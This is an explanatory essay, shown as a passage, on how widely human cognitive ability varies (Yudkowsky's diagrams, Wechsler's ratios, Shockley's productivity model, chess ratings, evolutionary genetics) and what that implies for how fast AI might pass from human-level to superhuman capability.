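# Why human intelligence varies within bounds, and what that implies for the speed of AI takeoff

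## The claim that human intelligence occupies a narrow band

People differ in cognitive ability, the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Some adults struggle to follow a bus timetable, while a few create new branches of mathematics. Yet their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, and even the ablest people on record had rivals who could follow their work. Psychologists and biologists study what determines the size of these differences, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same facts to forecast how fast AI will advance.

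The human range is the span from the weakest to the best human performance on a stated task and scale. If that range is narrow compared with what lies below and above it, a machine might go from poor human performance to better than any human in very little time. AI takeoff is the move from roughly human capability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The argument concerns differences among individuals, not between populations.

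### Two diagrams

The best-known version of the claim is a pair of drawings described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the dangers of AI. The first is a horizontal line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky calls this the scale of everyday life, since people deal socially only with other people. In the second drawing, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of the line, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right.

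He argues from anatomy that Einstein and the "village idiot" (his term, which stuck in the later debate) both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". He considers the gap in brain design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee far larger. Chimpanzees also have all three structures, so that list alone can't support the comparison. It depends on the idea that two humans differ from each other much less, in genes and in wiring, than either differs from an ape.

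Yudkowsky credits a third scale to Carl Shulman, who noticed that some academics seemed to have it in mind when they talked about enhanced humans. From left to right, it places mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" and Einstein at even intervals. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, came close to endorsing it. Yudkowsky recalls that Hofstadter saw the second diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and objected, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had read science fiction about planet-sized computers when he was twelve and expected to find those at the right of the line.

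He conceded in the same essay that this is generalising from fictional evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave better grounds for drawing a long line to the right in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015): a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second while a transistor switches billions of times, signals travel along nerve fibres at 100 metres a second at most, and a brain has to fit inside a skull while a computer can fill a warehouse. These hardware differences suggest there is room for intelligence above Einstein's, but they don't settle how far he stands from other people.

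Neither of Yudkowsky's lines has units, but he does say that he is measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". Hofstadter, in the remark as reported, doesn't say what he is measuring. If he was thinking of what Einstein achieved, the two men may not have disagreed.

### From the diagram to a forecast

Yudkowsky's essay contains no dates and no rate of progress. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) addresses timing by comparing AI progress to a railway journey on which human-level intelligence is one stop: "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station." In a talk a year later, he described the journey as many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the theoretical physicist.

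Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. The least and the most able people have brains of nearly the same design.
2. So only a small change of design separates their levels of ability.
3. AI developers cover distance in design at a pace that does not drop sharply around the human level.
4. So a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range soon leaves the top.

The third step usually goes unstated. The main objection is to the second step. Grace (2015) argued in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that the smartest people may just be better specimens of a shared design. If so, we can infer little from their similarity to everyone else about how hard it is to build a smarter machine.

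Bostrom supports the second step with evolutionary time. About 250,000 generations separate Witten from the last ancestor he shared with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned some 200 word-symbols. Complicated mechanisms take longer than that to evolve, so relatively minor changes must have been enough to produce the difference between them. But this argument is about apes and humans, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. If minor changes lead from an ape to Witten, the stretch from chimpanzee to village idiot should also be short, yet Bostrom expects it to take "even more years" of work. Either evolutionary distance is a poor guide to engineering time, or the rapid progress he predicts should begin well before AI reaches human level.

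Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives dates for both forecasts. Someone who trusts the everyday scale might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, AI that matched the mouse in 2020 and the chimpanzee in 2030 could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

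Alexander had found this convincing until he saw from Grace's records that game-playing programs took decades to improve from weak to champion play. He then assumed the opposite, that the human range is wide, and imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that matched a chimpanzee after five years and kept gaining four points a year would need another 45 years to match Einstein (Alexander rounds this to fifty). It would spend more than 37 of those years inside the human range. The scores are invented, so the example shows only that the village idiot could be far above a chimpanzee and still far below Einstein.

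A wide range would not guarantee a slow takeoff, though. Alexander reasoned that if evolution extended ability that far in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. Bostrom also quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Such an explosion could carry AI rapidly through a range of any width if it started early enough.

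### How much warning people would get

In practice, the two forecasts differ in how long AI will be useful and visible but still beatable. If AI takes years to move through the human range, machines will spend those years doing the work of a poor employee and then of a middling one. Employers and governments will see them coming, and accidents will happen while the systems are still weak enough for people to correct. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the breadth of the range determines how long people have between AI that matters economically and AI that could threaten human existence. Safety researchers who plan to try a method on today's system, watch it fail and repair it for the next one need that interval to be long.

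On the narrow-band view, AI would spend hardly any time in the human range. It would never spend years "employable but cognitively limited", as Grace puts it in summarizing the position she rejects. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates the speeds people had in mind. In its example of a moderate takeoff, AI still falls short of a smart adult late in 2065 and is far smarter than Einstein in 2066. A fast takeoff takes days or weeks.

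Extra time gives warning only if somebody notices the progress. Bostrom suggested that people may overlook growth in systems that still seem stupid, a point that members of a LessWrong reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 6*. The everyday scale of intelligence would encourage this mistake, because people distinguish finely between colleagues but very coarsely between a mouse and a chimpanzee. A machine could therefore improve enormously below the human range and still seem equally hopeless to most observers throughout.

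### Four senses of "narrow"

Much of the dispute comes from sliding between four different things that "narrow" can mean.

It can mean that people have similar brains, in anatomy, wiring and genes. This is what Yudkowsky's second diagram depicts.

The claim that human intelligence occupies a narrow band can mean that people get similar test scores, but the makers of intelligence tests set the spread of scores themselves. A score shows where someone ranks among people and doesn't measure how far people are from mice in intelligence.

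The claim can mean that people produce similar output, such as games won, theorems proved or programs written. *The range of human intelligence*, from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, judges the human range of output to be substantial relative to the space below it, while granting that no good measure of performance covers all possible minds. Output also reflects practice. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) notes that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would easily beat a novice while blindfolded, but that he has played for hours a day since he was five. The post argues that people learn at similar speeds, so learning ability varies far less than competence. Its evidence is everyday observation of lectures and reading speeds, which is weak support for such a general claim.

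Finally, "narrow" can mean that little design effort lies between two levels, where design effort is the research and engineering needed to build a system of a given ability. Design effort has no agreed unit, as AI Impacts admits, but it bears directly on takeoff. The other three senses matter to the forecast only as evidence about design effort.

A range can be narrow in one sense and wide in another. *Two explanations* describes a hundred identical widget-making machines and a vandal who breaks a different random part in each. Some machines stop, some slow down, and some run as before because the broken part was unimportant. The machines are still almost identical in design, but their output ranges from nothing to full speed.

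All four senses assume that levels of intelligence lie along a line. Critics of the diagrams often object that nobody can give every animal, person and program an IQ and put them in order. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, calls this a quibble, like refusing to worry about enormous machines because "largeness" is ill-defined. That answer is fair for a machine that exceeds people on every measure, but it works less well while AI is passing through the human range, when it may be ahead on some measures and behind on others. In 2017 Alexander gave the example of self-driving cars, which already had better reflexes than any human driver but coped worse with ice or with animals on the road. "Crossing time", the time AI takes to go from weak human performance to better than the best human, therefore has a definite value only for a specific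 task.

### Terms for describing differences among people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. General cognitive ability, or g, is the common factor behind these correlations. It summarises how scores vary together among people, so we can't compute it for a chimpanzee or a program from human data alone. An IQ test combines results from several kinds of task into a single score that estimates g.

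The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Test makers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. About 68 per cent of people therefore score between 85 and 115. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 32,000 above 160.

Variance is the square of the SD, so for IQ it is 225. To a first approximation, it is the sum of a part associated with genetic differences and a part associated with environmental differences. Heritability is the genetic share of the variance in one population at one time. A heritability of 0.5 means that genetic differences account for half the variance in that population, not that half of each person's intelligence comes from genes. If every child had the same schooling, environmental variance would shrink and heritability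 would rise, even though no genes had changed. Genes that are the same in everyone add nothing to heritability, even if they help build the human cortex.

Additive genetic variance is the part of genetic variance that comes from adding up the separate effects of variants, leaving out effects that depend on particular combinations. It matters most for how far selection can shift a population, because parents pass on single copies of their variants and break up the combinations. If one version of a variant has frequency *p* and each copy adds *a* points to the trait, the variant contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the additive variance.

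Intelligence is a polygenic trait, influenced by very many genetic variants, most of which have tiny effects. In a hypothetical case, 2,500 independent variants affect IQ, and each has a helpful version that has a frequency of one half and adds 0.3 points per copy. Each variant contributes 0.045 to the variance in IQ, and together they contribute 112.5, half of the total. Everyone has two copies of each variant, 5,000 in all, and the average person has the helpful version in 2,500. Good luck on some variants mostly cancels bad luck on others, so the standard deviation is only about 35 copies. Someone two standard deviations above average on this genetic component has about 2,571 helpful copies, 71 more than the average person, which add about 21 IQ points.

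Natural selection acts on a trait when people with different values of it leave different numbers of surviving children. Directional selection pushes the average up or down. Stabilising selection favours intermediate values, which tends to hold the average in place and reduce the spread. It acted on birth weight when very small and very large babies died more often than the rest. A stable average doesn't prove stabilising selection, because directional selection for higher ability would also leave the average unchanged if new harmful mutations lowered ability as fast as selection raised it.

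## How wide the human range is, and on what scale

IQ scores can't measure how wide the human range is, because they only rank people against one another. An IQ of 130 means that somebody did better than about 98 per cent of people of the same age, but it doesn't show how much better. If everyone became able to reason twice as well, the next edition of the test would still have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

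The IQ scale also lacks a true zero, a point at which none of the measured thing is left, so ratios between scores are meaningless. Height has a true zero, so a man of 180 centimetres is twice as tall as a child of 90 in any unit. Someone with an IQ of 160 scores 1.6 times the average, but if the test makers had chosen a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the same person would score 900, or 1.8 times the average. Celsius also lacks a true zero, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. But Celsius degrees are at least equal steps, whereas nobody has shown that the step from an IQ of 100 to 115 is the same amount of ability as the step from 145 to 160.

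Test makers chose to make scores follow a bell curve, and they could stretch the top half of the scale as far as they liked without changing anyone's rank. So the curve's thin tails don't show that nobody can be very far above average in intelligence either, though people sometimes infer this.

### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, the psychologist who designed the best-known IQ tests for adults, looked for an answer in measurements that do have a zero. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935, revised 1952), he collected about ninety sets of published data on physical traits, such as height and pulse rate, and on performance at tasks such as sorting cards. The samples ranged from about 200 people to the 96,239 American soldiers in the height data. For each measure, Wechsler imagined a thousand people lined up from lowest to highest and divided the value for the 999th by the value for the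 2nd.

Wechsler excluded the first and last person in each thousand because one freak case or measurement error could distort the result. Most statisticians would have used the standard deviation instead, but Wechsler objected that hardly any of his data followed a bell curve. The psychologist William Stephenson, who reviewed the book in 1936, thought the method unorthodox but fair.

Stephenson's review gives a sample of the ratios. The right-hand column of the table adds the standard deviation each ratio would imply if the measure followed a bell curve.

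| Measure | 999th person divided by 2nd | Implied SD, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 | under 1% |
| Height | 1.28 | 4% |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 | 7% |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 | 10% |
| High jump | 2.02 | 11% |
| IQ | 2.30 | 13% |
| Body weight | 2.44 | 14% |
| Card sorting | 2.50 | 14% |
| Learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 | 19% |

The ratios are small, and they tend to be larger for more complex traits. People who cite Wechsler usually say that the best of a thousand people is two to three times as good as the worst. That is about right for performance tests, but many bodily measures vary less.

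To get from a ratio to a standard deviation, take a trait with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Someone three standard deviations above the mean is at *m* + 3*s*, and someone three below is at *m* − 3*s*. (The 2nd and 999th people in a thousand are slightly closer in, at about 2.9.) If *r* is the ratio of the two values, then

*s*/*m* = (*r* − 1) / (3(*r* + 1)).

A ratio of 2 gives a standard deviation of one ninth of the mean (11 per cent), and a ratio of 3 gives one sixth (17 per cent). The best person in a thousand is therefore only 33 to 50 per cent better than average. If human intelligence varied this much, and if developers could add to an AI's intelligence at a steady rate, an AI that had taken twenty years to get from nothing to the human average would need another seven to ten years to match the best person in a thousand.

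The formula also shows that the ratio of best to worst depends heavily on the lowest score. If the standard deviation doubled from 17 to 33 per cent of the mean, the worst performer would score zero and the ratio would go from 3 to infinity, although the best performer would have moved only from 1.5 times the average to twice the average. This is a weakness when the ratio is used to forecast takeoff, because those forecasts are mostly about the top of the range.

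Nobody seems to have explained quantitatively why the figure should be two or three rather than ten or a hundred. A loose explanation is that people grow from the same plan, mutation pushes them away from it, and natural selection removes the worst departures, but no version of this has yet predicted a number. Wechsler was drawn to neat constants. He had once suggested that people differ at most by a factor of *e*, about 2.718, and in the book he found his ratios clustering around 1.26 and its square, cube and fourth power. Stephenson suspected him of "searching unconsciously for perfection".

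### What the ratios depend on

Even with a true zero, a ratio is partly arbitrary. The ratio of 1.53 for necks compares their circumferences. Comparing their cross-sectional areas would give 1.53 squared, or 2.34, although both quantities have a true zero. Body temperature fails Wechsler's own test, because a 4 per cent difference on an everyday thermometer shrinks to less than 1 per cent on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. IQ has the problem described above. In 1935 it was often calculated as a "mental age" divided by actual age, which gives it a zero of a sort, but a mental age is itself a comparison with other people.

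Stephenson made the most damaging objection. He concluded that Wechsler's small ratios hold for the body but probably not for "the purely psychological side of man". University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants each year, and by his account the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand would score 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. A sample of the whole population would have varied more than these applicants, and he thought the ratio could run into the hundreds. The test was timed, and a slow candidate who never finished a question got no marks for it.

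His example proves less than he thought. A score of 400 against 50 means eight times as many correct answers under one examiner's time limit. If the questions had been easier, the weaker candidates would have finished more of them and the ratio would have been smaller. The exam shows that mental ratios can be large on some tests, but it can't show that two or three is the wrong figure, because there is no correct figure independent of the test.

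The range depends as much on which people are included as on the units. Soldiers are a selected group, since armies turn away very short men. AI Impacts puts the full range of human height at a factor of about four, against Wechsler's 1.28. It also notes that people in a coma fail at almost any cognitive task, so a range that includes them always reaches down to zero. Wechsler's cut-offs exclude such cases. Someone interested in AI doing paid work would want to exclude them too, but would have to do so deliberately.

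Another criticism concerns the word "capacity", which Wechsler treated as a synonym for ability, according to *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, from Genetics and Human Agency, a project run by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer. A person's capacity is the most they could achieve, which may be more than they can do now. Wechsler's ratios describe how people performed when tested, after whatever schooling and practice they'd had, and he had no measurements of what they could reach.

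Untrained people differ little in their memory for digits, but training makes an enormous difference. Asked to repeat a string of digits in reverse order, most adults manage four or five, and few are far from that. People who train for memory competitions learn to recall hundreds of digits, so the narrow range among untrained adults is not a fixed limit set by the brain. A cheap computer stores trillions, so there is far more room above the best human than within the whole human range.

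### Why output varies so much more

Measured by output, people differ by much more than two or three to one. In a study published in 1957, the physicist William Shockley counted the papers and patents of scientists in research laboratories. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers are also said to differ tenfold, though that figure is disputed. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

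The Putnam result is striking but hard to interpret. Students who enter are already good at mathematics, and a score of zero means only that the questions were too hard for them. Nearly all of them would have scored close to full marks on a school algebra paper. Contests designed to separate the very best will always produce a spread like this.

Shockley's figures are harder to dismiss because he was counting real work. He also offered an explanation that makes them compatible with Wechsler's. To publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, write it up, and persist until a journal accepts it. Failure at any stage means no paper, so Shockley proposed that output is the product of the scores on these factors rather than their sum. With eight factors, someone 50 per cent better than a colleague on each one produces about 25 times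 as much (1.5⁸).

*Product Design vs Research* (2016), a post on an engineering blog, compares this formula to the Drake equation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, as something that isn't rigorous but is useful for provoking discussion. Shockley later became notorious for promoting eugenics, and according to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, the 1957 paper already shows the roots of those views. The arithmetic doesn't depend on them, because the eight factors don't have to be innate, or even be kinds of intelligence.

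However, the factor of 25 is easy to misuse. If each factor has a standard deviation of 17 per cent, as Wechsler's ratio of 3 implies, only about one person in 740 is at least 50 per cent better than average on any given factor. If the factors were independent, only one person in 10²³ would be that much better on all eight, and the world has fewer than 10¹⁰ people.

It is fairer to calculate how the product varies across a thousand people. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the spread of a sum of *n* independent terms grows only with the square root of *n*. So if the best in a thousand is *r* times as good as the worst on each of eight independent factors (and the logarithms follow a bell curve), the best is *r* to the power √8 times as good on the product. That is about 7 times for a ratio of 2, and about 22 times for a ratio of 3. If one person were best on every factor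 and another were worst on every factor, the figures would be 256 and 6,561. Real abilities are somewhat correlated, so the true figures should lie in between. Twofold and threefold differences like Wechsler's, on several factors at once, are therefore enough to produce Shockley's tenfold differences.

The model also shows how a trait could be indispensable to research and still be a poor guide to who does the most of it. If output is the product of eight equal and independent factors, each accounts for only an eighth of the variance in the logarithm of output. This would help explain a finding by Schwartz, who compared librarians with scholars in other fields in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*. He argued that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time are not useful for understanding who publishes more.

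Because the factors multiply, small gains on all of them can raise an AI's output a great deal, and one weakness can hold it down. A system that was 50 per cent better than a human researcher on all eight factors would produce about 25 times as much, so a modest advance in ability could carry it from the middle of the human range of output to well past the top. A system with twice the human score on seven factors and a hundredth of it on the eighth would produce only 2⁷ × 0.01, or 1.28 times the human level. Such a system might look mediocre for years and then improve a hundredfold when its developers raised the eighth factor to the human level.

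### Comparing the best with the median

Some people who think the human range is wide say that in mathematics, physics, fiction, programming, music and most games, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The median person could not have invented general relativity before 1920 and can't contribute anything to the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar prize for each. Such tasks don't distinguish an ordinary adult from a chimpanzee, because both fail.

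The last part of this argument is circular. People call those problems hard because almost nobody can solve them. Even if people differed only very slightly on some absolute scale of intelligence, there would still be problems that only the best could solve and on which everyone else would score zero. The existence of such problems therefore shows that some people are better than others, but not by how much.

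A repaired version uses whole activities, such as research in pure mathematics, instead of famous problems. It still seems true that the weakest adults can't do such research at all and that average ones would contribute very little. But most mental tasks require some minimum ability, and people tend to be interested in tasks whose minimum falls within the human range. They don't think of tasks that everyone can do, such as recognising a cup, as tests of intelligence, and they rarely attempt tasks that nobody can do. Any list of impressive human activities will therefore make the human range look wide. The range would look narrower on a list that included seeing, walking through a crowd and following a conversation.

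Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because the Elo rating system converts results into numbers. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent over many games. Very roughly, a player who moves at random would be rated near 0, the median chess player is rated about 1,000, and Magnus Carlsen about 2,850. In rating points, the gap between the median player and Carlsen is 1.85 times the gap between the random mover and the median player. Measured by the ratio of expected scores, it seems about 133 times as large, because Carlsen would outscore the median player by about 42,000 to 1, while the median player would outscore the random mover by about 316 to 1.

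Both calculations are correct, and they describe the same three players. Rating points are better for placing people along a line because they add up. A player who gains 50 points by solving puzzles and another 50 by studying openings has gained 100. Odds multiply, so gaps measured in odds can't be added this way. On the rating scale, the median player is about a third of the way from random play to Carlsen. This supports the claim that the median is nearer the bottom, but not by the orders of magnitude that its defenders sometimes suggest. The median human doesn't play chess at all, so placing that person on the scale requires an assumption about how much training they would get.

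### Learning rate and competence

Carlsen's rating also reflects years of practice, which is why Matthew Barnett, in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, separates learning ability from competence. He takes the distinction from Eric Drexler, a researcher on the future of technology, who noticed that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but an expert intelligent for already being good at something. Even a quick learner who takes a graduate mathematics course without the prerequisites will fall behind.

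Barnett himself thinks that people with the same background and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and that most people could learn whatever the most able people can if they really tried. He supports the second claim with an example from Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy. Four hundred years ago, about 15 per cent of Western Europeans could read. An educated person of the time might have guessed that 20 or 30 per cent were capable of it, but nearly everyone was. People who now guess that only a fifth of the population could master calculus may be making the same mistake.

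A person who needs ten times as long as a classmate to learn a subject may still learn it eventually, which fits the second form but contradicts the first. AI Impacts asserts, without giving data, that some people have to work ten times harder than others to pass their high school classes. A difference of that size would undermine the second form too, because a skill that takes the quickest people ten years to acquire would take the slowest a century.

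Wechsler's ratios are also evidence against equal learning rates. The largest that Stephenson quotes, 3.81, comes from a learning test, so in this small sample people differed more in learning than in jumping or card sorting. Comparing players with equal hours of practice is an imperfect test of learning rates, because people who progress quickly are more likely to enjoy the practice and keep at it. Barnett accepts that some people may be unable to learn calculus however hard they try, and attributes this to "broken parts" in a shared design.

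A fairer test would give people and animals the same unfamiliar task and count how many trials each needs to learn it. A psychology paper from the 1960s reported such a comparison for the oddity problem, in which the subject sees several objects and must pick the one that differs from the others. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the rule, chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760, and the quickest group of humans needed 138.

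The width of the human range again depends on how one compares the numbers. The slowest humans, who were young children, needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys and 622 more than the quickest humans, so by subtraction the two gaps are about equal. By division, the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many trials as the children, and the children needed 5.5 times as many as the quickest humans, so the human range is much wider than the gap between the children and the monkeys. The study was small and covered a single task. It also treats young children as the bottom of the human range, and a five-year-old is not a substitute for a slow adult. Still, the result fits poorly with Yudkowsky's second diagram, in which the ape should be far from every human and the humans should be nearly touching. The chimpanzees also hardly beat the monkeys, which is odd and suggests that this task isn't a good measure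 of whatever separates species.

A machine can match the best humans in competence but learn far less than they do from the same amount of experience. Barnett estimates that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. That is 2,000 times as many games, and AlphaGo quite possibly learned less per game than any human beginner. It made up the difference by playing faster than any human could. Anyone forecasting that AI will soon pass through the human range therefore has to specify whether they mean what the systems can do or how much experience they need to learn it.

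### Whether there is a single scale at all

Each of these measurements covers a single task, but the diagrams place whole minds on a line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such line exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. If one set of weights gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally sensible set could give a completely different figure.

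IQ doesn't justify placing humans and machines on a single scale, because the correlations that make it informative about people are a fact about one species. A program that does well on the puzzles in an IQ test may be very bad at things that every person with the same score can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for this mix of abilities far above the human level and others far below it, in which brilliant work is interrupted by mistakes that hardly any human would make. Such intelligence is strange only relative to ours, and humans would seem strange to a dolphin. People see optical illusions, and no one takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

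Their criticism applies to predictions of exponential growth in intelligence as well as to the drawings, because such growth requires a single quantity to plot against time. They also doubt that anyone can say how much flexible reasoning is worth compared with accumulated knowledge, a distinction close to Barnett's between learning and competence.

Some psychologists think a single quantity underlies at least part of the line. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that genetic changes set people apart from other animals mainly by letting the whole brain handle more information and pass more of it between memory, attention, learning and other systems. If they are right, we can sensibly put a monkey and a human on one scale, because the human brain has more of something the monkey brain also has. It wouldn't follow that the scale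 extends to machines, whose memory, speed and learning developers can change separately.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives a more practical reply. Under the heading *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, it grants that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no answer to which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart. Machines that surpass people at skills of great practical importance could be dangerous, and we can see this without working out the exact intelligence of a chatbot or a fruit fly.

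This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If one mind is better than another at every task, it scores higher overall under any weights that aren't negative. If it is better at nearly every task, only very lopsided weights will reverse the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this and still doubt that machines will surpass people at all or nearly all tasks, since they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built so differently from brains.

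But the reply establishes only an order, and the narrow-band claim is about distances. Suppose a chimpanzee, the village idiot, Einstein and some future machine each surpass the one before at every task that matters. Two people could agree on that order and still space the four differently, one drawing Yudkowsky's diagram and the other the everyday one. To measure the distances, they would have to choose a task and a unit, and they would get different pictures from chess ratings, odds of winning, trials to learn a rule or papers published.

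## Why human brains are built alike

Biologists can explain why human brains share a design without knowing how much people differ in ability. The explanation starts with sexual reproduction. A child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so if a mechanism needs a particular set of genetic variants, descendants will soon lack some of them unless nearly everyone carries the whole set. Tooby and Cosmides based a general account of human psychology on this fact in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990).

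### How sex breaks up rival designs

The parts of a complicated organ depend on one another, like the parts of a car engine. If an engineer redesigns one engine part, the engine usually stops working unless the other parts change to match. It still runs if a part works slightly better or worse, or if a hose is a different colour. Random mutation hardly ever changes many parts at once in a coordinated way, so evolution mostly makes small changes to a design that already works.

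Suppose a new mental mechanism needs ten variants, each with a frequency of 50 per cent, and that people inherit them independently. The chance that a sperm or egg carries all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. If the mechanism works only in people who get the full set from both parents, about one person in a million has it. If a single copy of each variant is enough, about one person in 18 has it, but only about one in six of that person's children would have it too.

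The odds improve only when every variant is close to universal:

| Frequency of each variant | Sperm or eggs with all 10 | Sperm or eggs with all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

According to Tooby and Cosmides, real organs need hundreds or thousands of genes.

Evolution avoids the problem by adding one gene at a time, as Yudkowsky describes in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Gene B, which works only alongside A, can then spread because most people have A. Once other genes rely on A, a mutation that would have improved A in isolation may stop them working, so A stays as it is. One reader objected that B could start spreading when only a fifth of people had A, as long as B didn't harm the rest. That seems right, but both genes still end up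 nearly universal if they remain useful.

This is why Yudkowsky thinks that only "engine tweaks" separate Einstein from the village idiot. Einstein had at most a dozen fairly common gene variants that happened to work well together, and each of his children would have inherited about half of them.

Humans can have two designs, male and female, because men and women carry nearly all the same genes, including those for building the other sex. A gene on the Y chromosome switches between the two programmes. In ants, the switch is diet, which determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen. Einstein could in principle have had a switch turned on that is off in most people, but then they would be carrying the machinery of genius unused, and nobody has found any sign of that.

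The remaining variation is in settings and faults. Tooby and Cosmides describe a mechanism for aggression that everyone has, but with an inherited threshold, so that some people are provoked more easily. They also imagine otherwise identical brains, each with 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places and a few larger ones. The small lesions represent ordinary genetic diversity and the large ones represent seriously harmful mutations.

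They think disease maintains much of the ordinary diversity. Parasites adapt to the most common proteins in their hosts, which gives people with rare proteins an advantage. Similarly, if three houses have the same floor plan but are made of wood, brick and stone, termites will eat only the wooden one. On this view, many inherited differences in mental ability are side effects of a defence against infection. This is more speculative than the argument from recombination, which doesn't depend on it.

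### What recombination can't rule out

The argument applies only to variants that depend on one another to work. If 2,500 variants each add a fraction of an IQ point, as in the earlier example, each one helps regardless of which others a person has. Recombination shuffles them and leaves people with different totals. Tooby and Cosmides accept this, and expect people to differ in memory, verbal skill and nearly everything else that comes in degrees. Their argument limits the kind of difference between people but not its size, so it can't show that the human range of performance is narrow.

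Selection can also preserve variety when a type does better the rarer it is. Predators learn to look for prey of the most common colour, so prey of an unusual colour survive more often until they become common. The same could happen with temperament if aggressive people do well among peaceful ones but injure one another when there are many of them. Such frequency-dependent selection can keep alternative versions of a gene in a population indefinitely, but it doesn't by itself keep a set of ten genes together.

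Linked clusters of genes can produce complex differences within a species. Sometimes a stretch of chromosome is reversed, which is called an inversion. The reversed stretch hardly recombines with the normal version, so its genes pass to the next generation as a block. Biologists call such a block a supergene if it controls a complex trait. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male. Independents are large and defend territories, Satellites display alongside them, and the small Faeders look like females and mate by stealth. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues, 2022) explains that one inversion, about 3.8 million years old, controls these differences. An inversion in the white-throated sparrow contains about 1,000 genes, according to *The Genomic Complexity of a Large Inversion in Great Tits*.

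So different designs can coexist in a sexual species, but survival and reproduction can suffer. A ruff embryo with two inverted copies dies. In captivity, Faeder females raised about 3 chicks for every 25 raised by Independent females, and Giraldo-Deck and colleagues calculated that a Faeder male must father nearly three times the average number of young for the type to persist.

*Genomic architecture and functional effects of potential human inversion supergenes* (Campoy, Puig and colleagues, 2022) reports practically no described cases of supergenes in humans. The best candidate is an inversion on chromosome 17. Its rarer version is associated with a slightly smaller brain and lower cognitive ability, but also with differences in blood cells, lung function, bone density and the age of puberty. The inversion looks like a block of genes that slightly changes many traits at once, and nothing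 about it suggests a second kind of mind.

### Buffering and chance in development

Shared genes produce similar brains only if development can withstand small disturbances. The embryologist Conrad Waddington argued in 1942 that it can, and named this buffering canalisation. He later pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. A small push sends the ball up the side, but it rolls back and comes out at the same place.

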